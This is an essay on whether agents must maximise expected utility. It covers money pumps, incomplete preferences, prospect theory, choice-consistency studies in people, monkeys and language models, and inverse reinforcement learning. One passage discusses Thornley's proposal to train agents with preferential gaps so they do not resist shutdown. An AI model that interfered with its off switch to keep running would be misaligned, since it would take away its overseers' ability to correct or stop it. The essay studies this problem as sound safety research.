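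The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences. You start with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album for both, and you might accept, since you don't prefer what you have. Then someone offers you the egg alone for the album, and you might accept that too, which would leave you with the egg but without the dollar.

Your preferences allowed you to accept both offers, but unlike those of the woman with the ice cream, they didn't require you to accept either. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

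He also argues that this policy never forces you to act against your preferences, provided that your strict preferences are transitive and you know in advance which offers you will get. Suppose you had turned down A, and the policy now forbade B because it was worse than A, leaving you with C, which was worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so if you had looked ahead, you would have kept A.

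The policy needed one correction. Suppose you turn down a guaranteed $50 for a 50% chance of $200, and you win nothing. Under the policy, you would then have to refuse an offer of $49 because you had turned down $50, which would be silly. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where you have learned nothing new since you turned the option down.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley's main target was a claim that had been common in discussions of AI safety for about fifteen years. According to this claim, "coherence theorems" show that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He went through the theorems that people cite and found that none of them shows this:

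- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences as well as its utilities.
- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief.
- The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

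Many of the replies were about the title. Several readers thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously counts as a coherence theorem in a looser sense. Thornley answered that people can use the term however they like, but the claim about dominated strategies is still false. He seems right, since an agent with the egg-and-album preferences and a good memory is a counterexample.

Gustafsson made a more serious objection in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Once you have the album, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so he asks what reason you have to refuse the egg alone, which you like no less than the album. He thinks a rational agent should consider only the options it still has. He also points out that avoiding money pumps can't be the only reason to follow Thornley's policy, because completing your preferences would avoid them just as well.

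Thornley replies that Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, whereas the claim in AI safety is a prediction about what advanced systems will do. An AI might follow the policy even if a philosopher could find no reason for it to do so at the moment of choice. This is a fair point, but it makes the dispute empirical, and nobody has much evidence about which solution a system would adopt.

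Another objection is that an agent following the policy will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. After you have chosen the album over the egg and the dollar, you behave as if you preferred the album to the egg alone. Thornley accepts that this must eventually happen if the agent turns down a wide enough range of options, but the agent could take a very long time to do that, or never do it. Meanwhile, an observer with some idea of what the agent cares about could detect a gap in its preferences. Suppose the agent chooses the egg over the album, and later willingly trades the egg for the album. If it then refuses to trade the album for the egg and a dollar, it can't have been indifferent between the egg and the album.

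Gaps also weaken the case for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that looks ahead will realise that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, so it will choose A at the start. Thornley relied on this answer at first, but later became less sure that we should assume advanced AI systems will know their future offers. The money pump still works on an agent that doesn't know them.

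Such an agent can behave strangely even with foresight. If choosing A at the start costs a penny, it will pay to avoid the later offers, although it might have chosen C for free if nobody had planned to make those offers. Thornley calls this irrational but notes that it isn't dominated, because the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

*The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but don't resist shutdown. An agent that preferred to keep running would have a reason to interfere with the off switch. If it were indifferent, a small benefit could give it a reason. If it had a preferential gap, meaning that it neither preferred one option nor was indifferent between them, a small benefit might not be enough to create a preference.

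### Agents made of sub-agents

An agent with gaps in its preferences can still have orderly preferences of a different kind. We can picture it as a committee in which each member has a complete utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another only if all its members agree. In the case of the egg and the album, one member could be a collector who cares most about the egg, and the other a sentimentalist who cares most about the album. Both like an extra dollar, so they agree that the egg with a dollar beats the egg alone, but they disagree about whether the egg, with or without the dollar, beats the album.

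John Wentworth once defended this picture as a natural alternative to the single utility maximiser. He recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* that he had argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can't be exploited, even though the market itself doesn't maximise a utility. The trades it will accept depend on what it already has. Similarly, a committee whose members can each veto a trade might keep whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, and never pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with. He concluded that we could view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as such a committee.

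He later turned against this view because of Nate Soares's argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The committee members can make contracts with one another. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to give the collector 3 units of utility and take 1 from the sentimentalist, or to do the reverse. If both members can veto, whoever would lose rejects the offer, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit. A committee that kept making agreements like this would behave as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities, which is a single utility function.

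*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this. Wentworth argues that if the members can make any contract they like, and the system ends up at a choice that isn't dominated, it will almost certainly have removed gaps like the one between the egg and the album. The members still have to bargain over how much weight each gets, and different weights would give the same committee a different utility function. The utility function is therefore a product of the negotiation and need not have existed inside the agent beforehand.

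The argument depends heavily on the contracts. Whichever member loses from an offer will want to break the agreement when the offer arrives, so something has to enforce the agreement. Courts do this for companies, but it is less clear what would do it for competing drives inside a brain. Thornley also objected that the losses come from letting each member veto every trade as it arrives, and that other rules for acting on incomplete preferences avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in those preferences. An agent may also have gaps for reasons unrelated to committees. For example, it might lack the information or computing time to compare an egg with an album.

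### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Even if every violation of the axioms could in principle cost an agent money, avoiding them all might not be worth the trouble. Bales considers the argument that developers will work very hard to make AI systems competent, and that competent systems won't let others exploit them. He thinks the benefits of obeying the axioms are smaller than they look, and the drawbacks larger.

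He begins with organisations that already face strong competition. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote. Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences form the same kind of cycle as those of the woman with the ice cream. Yet companies haven't abandoned majority voting, presumably because few of them meet anyone who can exploit the cycle.

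A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Someone who wants to exploit an agent also has easier methods, such as lying to it or knowing more about the stock market, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against those. The effort put into making a system's preferences consistent might therefore do more good if spent on teaching it about finance.

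Consistency can also take a lot of computation. Maximising expected utility exactly is intractable if an agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world, so any real system would have to approximate it. Bales mentions another drawback of consistency, which arises when an AI with cyclic preferences builds its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give its successor consistent preferences, it has to drop one of these, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor may then pay to get A instead of C, even though its creator prefers C.

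Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure to be competent will push systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a real danger. He also suspects that the completeness pump succeeds if the aim is just to model how AI systems behave, although he doesn't defend this in detail. Katja Grace had already argued for a similarly weak claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which treats the arguments as evidence of a pressure on agents. A pressure is more plausible than a guarantee, but it can be weak, and the board's voting rule shows that an organisation can tolerate a violation for a long time.

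### Does everything maximise some utility?

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in 2018. Even if an advanced agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, we may learn nothing from this, because every possible agent acts that way.

Bales illustrates this with someone who trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. She may like having a banana after the first trade, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third. Her preferences then contain no cycle if an outcome includes the time at which she has each fruit. She has spent 3 pennies on what she wanted, even though the trades look like a money pump.

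The same trick works for any behaviour. If we give a utility of 1 to the complete history of what an agent does and 0 to every other history, the agent has maximised its utility, even if it only twitched or walked into a wall.

This is also a problem for money-pump arguments. Thornley points out that if someone keeps paying to exchange ice creams, we can call this a loss only if we assume that she cares about flavours and not about sequences of trades. So we can't predict anything from the premise that agents avoid losing what they value until we specify what they value.

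One reply is to restrict what the utility can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth (2024) considers a world where each action has a definite result and the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot comes in by one of two doors, and from either door it can end the day in the kitchen or the garage. If it goes to the kitchen from one door and the garage from the other, no strict preference between the two rooms fits its behaviour. The fruit trader fails in a similar way if she cares only about what she has at the end, since she could have had the apple and the 3 pennies. We have to assume that these agents prefer some final states to others, because any behaviour is consistent with being indifferent between all of them.

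The other reply is that the utility function should be simple. This seems to me too quick if left informal, but we can make it more exact by counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, but only 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions that are 100 bits long. Suppose each description specifies a utility function that, given the agent's beliefs, leads to one particular sequence. Then at most one sequence in 2⁹⁰⁰ fits any of these utility functions. If an agent's choices do fit one, we have learned a lot about the agent and can use the same function to predict its next choices. The utility function that Shah's trick produces doesn't help with either, because it takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself.

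Simplicity depends on the reference machine, as it does for universal intelligence. But no language can give short descriptions to more than a tiny fraction of all possible behaviours, so claiming that an agent maximises a simple utility function always rules out most of them.

We also have to restrict the agent's beliefs. A thirsty man who walks away from a well might still be maximising a simple utility function if he believes the water is poisoned. Bales suggests assuming that an advanced system's beliefs roughly match the evidence and that its utility function is simple, either because simple functions are easier to compute or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity.

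These assumptions give the claim content, but they come from outside the theorem, and they may account for most of what the claim predicts. For example, if we know that a chess program tries to win and understands the rules, we can predict a lot about its play without asking whether its preferences are continuous.

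## Do the choices of people, animals and language models fit a utility function?

A chess program's goal is easy to guess because somebody built it to win. With people, animals and language models, researchers have to offer them choices and check whether any utility function fits what the subjects choose. Some tests require the choices to maximise expected utility, while others require only that a consistent ranking could explain them, which is a much easier condition to meet.

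### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In the first, you can have $1 million for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, a combination that violates expected utility theory.

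No utility function fits both answers. Give nothing a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million some utility m in between. Someone who takes the certain million must have

m > 0.89m + 0.10, and therefore 0.11m > 0.10.

Someone who takes the chance of $5 million in the second choice must have 0.10 > 0.11m, which is the opposite. No value of m satisfies both conditions, however much the person likes money.

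The violated axiom is independence. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million. If we replace that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing, we get the second choice, so a person who obeys the axiom must keep the same preference between the two options.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums on 72 people in 1979. Of these, 82% preferred a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

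We could reconcile these choices with expected utility by saying that getting nothing feels worse after you have turned down a guaranteed million. It probably does, but describing outcomes in this much detail can make any choices look consistent, as it did for the fruit trader.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a different rule, called prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and near-certainties were less certain.

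The table applies this to Allais's choices, with a utility of 0.8 for $1 million. The last column uses the probability-weighting formula that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

| Option | Expected utility | Value with weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 0.812 | 0.767 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.088 | 0.156 |
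| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.100 | 0.186 |

The riskier option has the higher expected utility both times. With weighted probabilities, the certain $1 million scores higher in the first choice and the chance of $5 million scores higher in the second, which matches people's answers. The weighting counts the 1% chance of nothing as about 9%, but the difference between 10% and 11% as only about 1%.

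Two other results from 1979 fit the same theory. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. When they turned the original gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker than in 1979. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated a later Tversky and Kahneman problem and found that 84% of people avoided risk when the problem involved gains, and a smaller majority, 56%, avoided it when the problem involved losses.

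The usual pattern of human choice does not fit expected utility, and this is one of the better-replicated findings in psychology. People may still have something like a utility. Prospect theory assigns a value to each outcome, but weights those values by something other than the stated probabilities.

### How nearly do people maximise anything?

A looser test is whether a person's choices could maximise any utility function at all, not just expected utility. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 members of a Dutch survey panel. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at prices that changed each round. At the end, a computer randomly picked one round and one of its two accounts, and the person received what that account held.

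Suppose a woman has 100 tokens to spend. In one round, a dollar in the red account costs one token and a dollar in the blue account costs two. She chooses $20 in red and $40 in blue. In a second round the prices are swapped, and she chooses $40 in red and $20 in blue. In each round she could have bought her choice from the other round for 80 tokens and had 20 left over. If she always wants more money, the first round implies that she prefers her first choice to her second, and the second round implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

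Her consistency score is 0.80 because the contradiction disappears only once we shrink her budgets to 80% of their size. A score of 1 normally means that some utility function fits all her choices. Economists call this score the critical cost efficiency index. Choi and colleagues found an average of about 0.88.

The score of 0.88 should be compared with what someone choosing at random would get. With only the two rounds above, a random chooser contradicts himself only if he spends more than two thirds of his tokens on the more expensive account both times. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so he gets a perfect score eight times out of nine. With 25 rounds, there are 300 pairs of rounds that could conflict, and almost no random chooser avoids every conflict. Simulated random choosers score about two thirds on average, so the panel did much better than chance but was not fully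 consistent.

Choi and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in the experiment had 15–19% more household wealth. That fits the idea that inconsistent choices waste money, but a correlation can't show that consistency made anyone richer. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared experimental choices with supermarket records for 1,055 consumers and found no correlation between how consistent people were in the two settings. If consistency came from one well-ordered utility that a person applies everywhere, we would expect at least some correlation.

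The score can equal 1 even when the choices break the rules, as Murphy and Banerjee (2015) showed in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*. Violations of this kind were the majority in three of the four studies they reviewed. Odd choices can also get a perfect score. Someone who puts every token in the red account at any price gets a 1, because a utility function that counts only red dollars fits his choices. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so when red is expensive he gives up a 50% chance of $100 for a 50% chance of $50.

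### Monkeys

Monkeys will choose between gambles for juice, and the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues at Cambridge have used these choices to test the axioms one at a time.

The continuity axiom fit monkeys' choices well. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys systematically traded the size of a reward against its probability, and that they were indifferent between a reward and a gamble at close to the points the theory implies. The experimenters could therefore put the rewards on a numerical scale, as we did with the umbrella and the bus.

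Choices fit the independence axiom less well. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices in tests like Allais's and like the one in which Kahneman and Tversky divided the probabilities by four. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences, possibly because they had so much practice with the gambles, but the strength of those preferences often changed. For example, a monkey might choose one gamble 80% of the time and its counterpart only 60%. A model with weighted probabilities explained the choices better than expected utility did.

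We should expect a noisy chooser's preference to weaken somewhat even if the chooser obeys the axiom. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so mistakes become more common and the choices move towards fifty-fifty. This explanation doesn't work for tests like Allais's, where the difference in expected utility stays the same. The comparison between models is therefore better evidence against expected utility than a count of weakened preferences.

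Monkeys violate independence in much the same way as people. *Risky choice* describes the shifts in monkeys' choices as similar in frequency and strength to those reported for humans. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, tested both species for such violations and found comparable choices. The human pattern is therefore unlikely to result only from people misunderstanding percentages in a questionnaire.

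Monkeys' choices, like people's, fail to fit a utility function mainly when the options involve probabilities. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* describes a set-up without risk, in which two macaques reached for one of two bundles, each containing two liquids in varying amounts. Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Schultz had reported in 2017 that monkeys choosing between similar bundles act as if they were maximising a utility.

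### Utility Engineering

Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

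They then fitted a utility to the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility and a variance, as if the language model drew a slightly different utility from a bell curve each time. If one outcome has an average of 1, another has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the language model should choose the first about 76% of the time. The test of this model is whether utilities fitted to some of the answers predict the others.

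Utility functions fit the choices of larger and more capable models better. These models' preferences also contained fewer cycles. If coin tosses decided every choice between pairs of three options, the choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the gap between the utility of a lottery and the average utility of its possible results narrowed as models became more capable. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

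Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to estimate each outcome's utility from the internal activity it produced in the model. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the activity contains information about which outcome the model will pick, but not that the information causes the choice. Training on human writing is also likely to make a model represent how desirable people find things, and the probes might be detecting that.

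### Wording, order and format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they presented the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

The order of the options sometimes mattered. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick one. They point out that it always chose $10,000 over the car and always chose the car over $1,000. This is a good argument for that example, and treating such answers as fifty-fifty also improved the fit across many models. But their interpretation assumes that a model with no clear preference must be indifferent, which someone who believes in preferential gaps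 would deny.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' rankings of values change when they don't have to choose. In the study, 24 models compared 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then chose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflict. When the models had to choose every time, the rankings from the two tasks often agreed poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. That correlation rose to about 0.7 when the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, apparently because this removed the comparisons on which the model had no firm preference. But when they could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a complete ranking from a model that wouldn't otherwise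 give one.

Changes in wording can have large effects too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between ordinary and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose premium when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple sharing games, but that hiding the social context changed their choices. A utility function fitted to one set of prompts may therefore fail to predict choices on another. Such results don't rule out a utility function, since a treat may be worth more than a routine purchase.

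Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, raise a more basic objection to fitting one utility per model. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items within lists of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes, varying the wording, order and labels. If a model's answers came from a single ranking with random noise, and it picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, then it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

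However, the rule holds only if every item has the same amount of noise, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model in which the noise can differ between items. Suppose B and C have nearly fixed utilities of 0.5 and 0, while A's utility averages 1 but varies enormously. B will almost always beat C, yet A may beat C only 54% of the time. Many of the violations might therefore be compatible with the utilities in *Utility Engineering*.

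A utility function puts all options in a single ranking, so it can't produce a cycle of preferences, however noisy the choices are. In one dilemma, the model gpt-oss-20b had to decide whom to sacrifice. It usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent rankings. Fitting the choices in moral dilemmas took almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, one for Gemma 4 31B, and between two and three for the human data. They take this as a sign of plural values, but it also took almost five rankings to fit OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of the populations of American cities, a task with only one right answer. Some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing. The seven models are also fairly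 small, so the result is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent.

### Do models act on their stated preferences?

Answering "A" or "B" has no consequences for the model. If the answers reflect something that drives its behaviour, they should predict what it does in other situations.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the same models for advice on where to give in separate conversations. All five recommended giving to the recipients they had preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often when asked about recipients they liked less.

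The effect on work was much weaker. The models answered reading questions for a user who would donate the prize money to a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The differences were tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for its least preferred recipient to 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

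Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test. They repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out answers. Each model then wrote pairs of essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prize for one piece in each pair was an outcome the model had ranked high, and the prize for the other was one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

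The models did have room to improve. When Zhou and Ackerman told them how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations improved. Prizes that almost anyone would consider harmful made the work worse. So the fitted utilities predicted further answers of the same kind well, but did not help predict effort.

That doesn't prove the preferences were empty. A conscientious surgeon operates as carefully on a patient she dislikes as on a friend, and training a model to be helpful may likewise make it work equally carefully whatever its preferences. Results may also differ between tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in one task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

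### What a good or poor fit shows

If a utility function fits an agent's past choices and predicts new ones, the agent has a revealed utility in a useful sense, at least for choices of that kind. The people dividing tokens, the monkeys choosing between drinks and the large language models choosing between "A" and "B" all come close to having one. The supermarket records and the writing competition suggest that a revealed utility can cover only a narrow range of choices.

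A good fit is still weak evidence of an internal utility because consistency is easy to produce. If an agent always picked whichever charity came first in the alphabet, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would predict all of them. Slama and colleagues found that their models could rank names alphabetically almost without error when asked, but this doesn't show that the models valued names near the start of the alphabet. A consistent ranking shows that the choices follow some stable rule, which could be a preference, a habit or a summary of what people usually say they want.

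A poor fit also doesn't show that an internal utility is missing. Suppose a robot stores a number for every outcome and uses those numbers to make each decision, but misreads a 1% risk as 9%. It will make Allais's choices and fail the test of expected utility, even though all its decisions depend on an internal utility. A thirsty monkey may value juice less with every sip, so its choices over an afternoon conflict even though each one followed its utility at the time. A system that switches between several internal utilities could produce cycles like gpt-oss-20b's.

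## Can an agent's utility be inferred from its behaviour?

A robot that misreads a 1% risk as 9% may still have a consistent utility, but an observer who assumed it read the odds correctly would infer the wrong utility. To infer an agent's utility from its behaviour, we need some idea of how it turns what it wants into what it does.

AI researchers study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward and a program learns a policy that gets as much of it as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward. "Reward" here means whatever the agent is trying to get, so it serves as the agent's utility. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

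### Many rewards fit one policy

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally and worked out which rewards are compatible with its policy. A reward is compatible if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy.

Suppose a mouse has two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. Whenever we put it in A, it moves to B and stays there. From this we can infer only that a step in B is worth at least as much as a step in A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy this condition, but so do 3 and 7, or 0 and 0.

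Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate several causes of this ambiguity. One is harmless, because rewards of 0 and 1 differ from rewards of 3 and 7 only in their zero point and unit. Another is that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. A mouse that gets no reward anywhere does equally well with every policy, so it might happen to follow the one we observe.

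The ambiguity can also come from observing too little behaviour. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, but another square, y, may be rewarding too if the agent takes a shortest route through y whenever there is one.

Early methods chose among the possible rewards by a rule of thumb, such as preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This always produces an answer, but it adds no evidence about the agent. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, with rewards from 0 to 10. The best method given only one maze typically misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

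### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh address this by watching the same agent in several environments. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, and the mouse can stay at x or y and collect its reward at every step. We build walls so that y is 4 steps away in one direction and x is further away in the other. If the mouse goes to x when x is 10 steps away but to y when x is 11 steps away, then the reward at y must be between 0.8⁷ and 0.8⁶ times the reward at x, or about 21% to 26% of it.

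An observer who could build any environment would need few experiments to infer an agent's utility. Amin and Singh's procedure finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, comparing many pairs in each experiment. It then uses gambles to place every other state between those two, as we did with the umbrella and the bus. With 64 states, it needs 6 experiments to find the best, 6 to find the worst, and 7 more to place all the others to within about 1% of the scale.

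Amin and Singh admit that no real observer has this much control. The procedure also never rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and it depends on the agent making no mistakes.

### Agents that make mistakes

Many methods assume instead that the agent is noisily rational. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's value to the agent and β measures its reliability. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The observer can learn more under this assumption, because the agent's mistakes are evidence of how close its options are in value. The assumption also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, unless the agent chooses at random.

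Yet *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a single policy doesn't determine the reward. In a state with four actions, there are four rewards to find, but the policy supplies only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four actions must add up to 1. This leaves one number per state undetermined.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies exactly which changes to a reward leave such a policy unchanged. For example, suppose a mouse starts in the right half of a maze. We add 5 points to its reward whenever it enters the left half, and subtract 5 whenever it leaves that half or the trial ends there. If the mouse doesn't discount later rewards, these changes always cancel by the end of the trial, so it has no reason to behave differently, even though the reward for many individual steps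 has changed.

### When nobody knows how the agent plans

All these methods assume a rule that connects the agent's reward to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without one. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the agent's competence and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

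Suppose a woman takes her umbrella whenever the forecast is rain and leaves it at home whenever the forecast is sun. The table gives three explanations. R is a reward of 1 for doing what the forecast suggests and 0 for doing the opposite.

| Explanation | Rain: reward for taking it / leaving it | Sun: reward for taking it / leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational pursuer of R | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | The highest reward |
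| Anti-rational pursuer of −R | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | The lowest reward |
| Device with no goal | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | A fixed rule: "take it if the forecast is rain" |

The anti-rational woman wants to get soaked, but she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. She and the other two behave identically in every situation, so we can't tell them apart by watching for longer or by running clever experiments. Asking her doesn't help either. Her answer is another action, so she would tell us that she wanted to stay dry.

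This kind of ambiguity would hardly matter in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make exactly the same predictions, we can use either. But a friend who wants to help this woman has to choose an explanation, because if the anti-rational one is right, he should hide her umbrella.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Occam's razor does not rule out the explanation that the woman is anti-rational, although nobody would call it the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and by that measure this explanation is almost as simple as the rational one. We can turn a program for one explanation into a program for the other by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back, which takes only a few extra bits. Each extra bit doubles the odds against the longer program, so a few bits could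 still favour the rational explanation, but this preference would come from the choice of reference machine rather than from her behaviour.

The device does just as well, because it is always close to the simplest explanation available. Running any explanation that combines a planner with a reward generates the policy, so the shortest description of the policy is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. Adding "and she has no goal" to that description takes only a few more bits.

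Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that, for real people, the explanation we would find sensible is much more complex than the device, because a sensible explanation has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to separate the part of each price that reflects the person's tastes from the part that comes from the irrelevant number. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about Allais's choices.

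This last claim is a conjecture, but the argument holds without it, because we can't use simplicity to identify the sensible explanation if other explanations are about as simple.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observers cannot derive these assumptions from any amount of behaviour, but people must already share some of them, since we constantly judge one another's motives and often agree.

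Stronger assumptions recover more of the reward, but they cause worse errors when they are false.

| Assumption | What the observer can recover | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | The reward, up to its zero and unit, if the observer can choose the environments and the reward isn't constant | Every mistake looks like a preference |
| The agent is noisily rational | The reward, up to changes like the cancelling payments | Mistakes that the agent keeps repeating look like preferences |
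| The agent has particular known biases | Both the biases and the preferences, in favourable cases | Biases that nobody included look like preferences |

A smoker may want to quit but still smoke every day. An observer who assumes that she acts optimally will conclude that she wants to smoke. Allowing for random mistakes makes little difference, because random mistakes would not all go the same way. But if she throws her cigarettes away every evening and buys more every morning, an observer whose model includes impatience can explain this as a lasting wish to quit that she gives up when a cigarette is nearby. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer such biases and preferences together.

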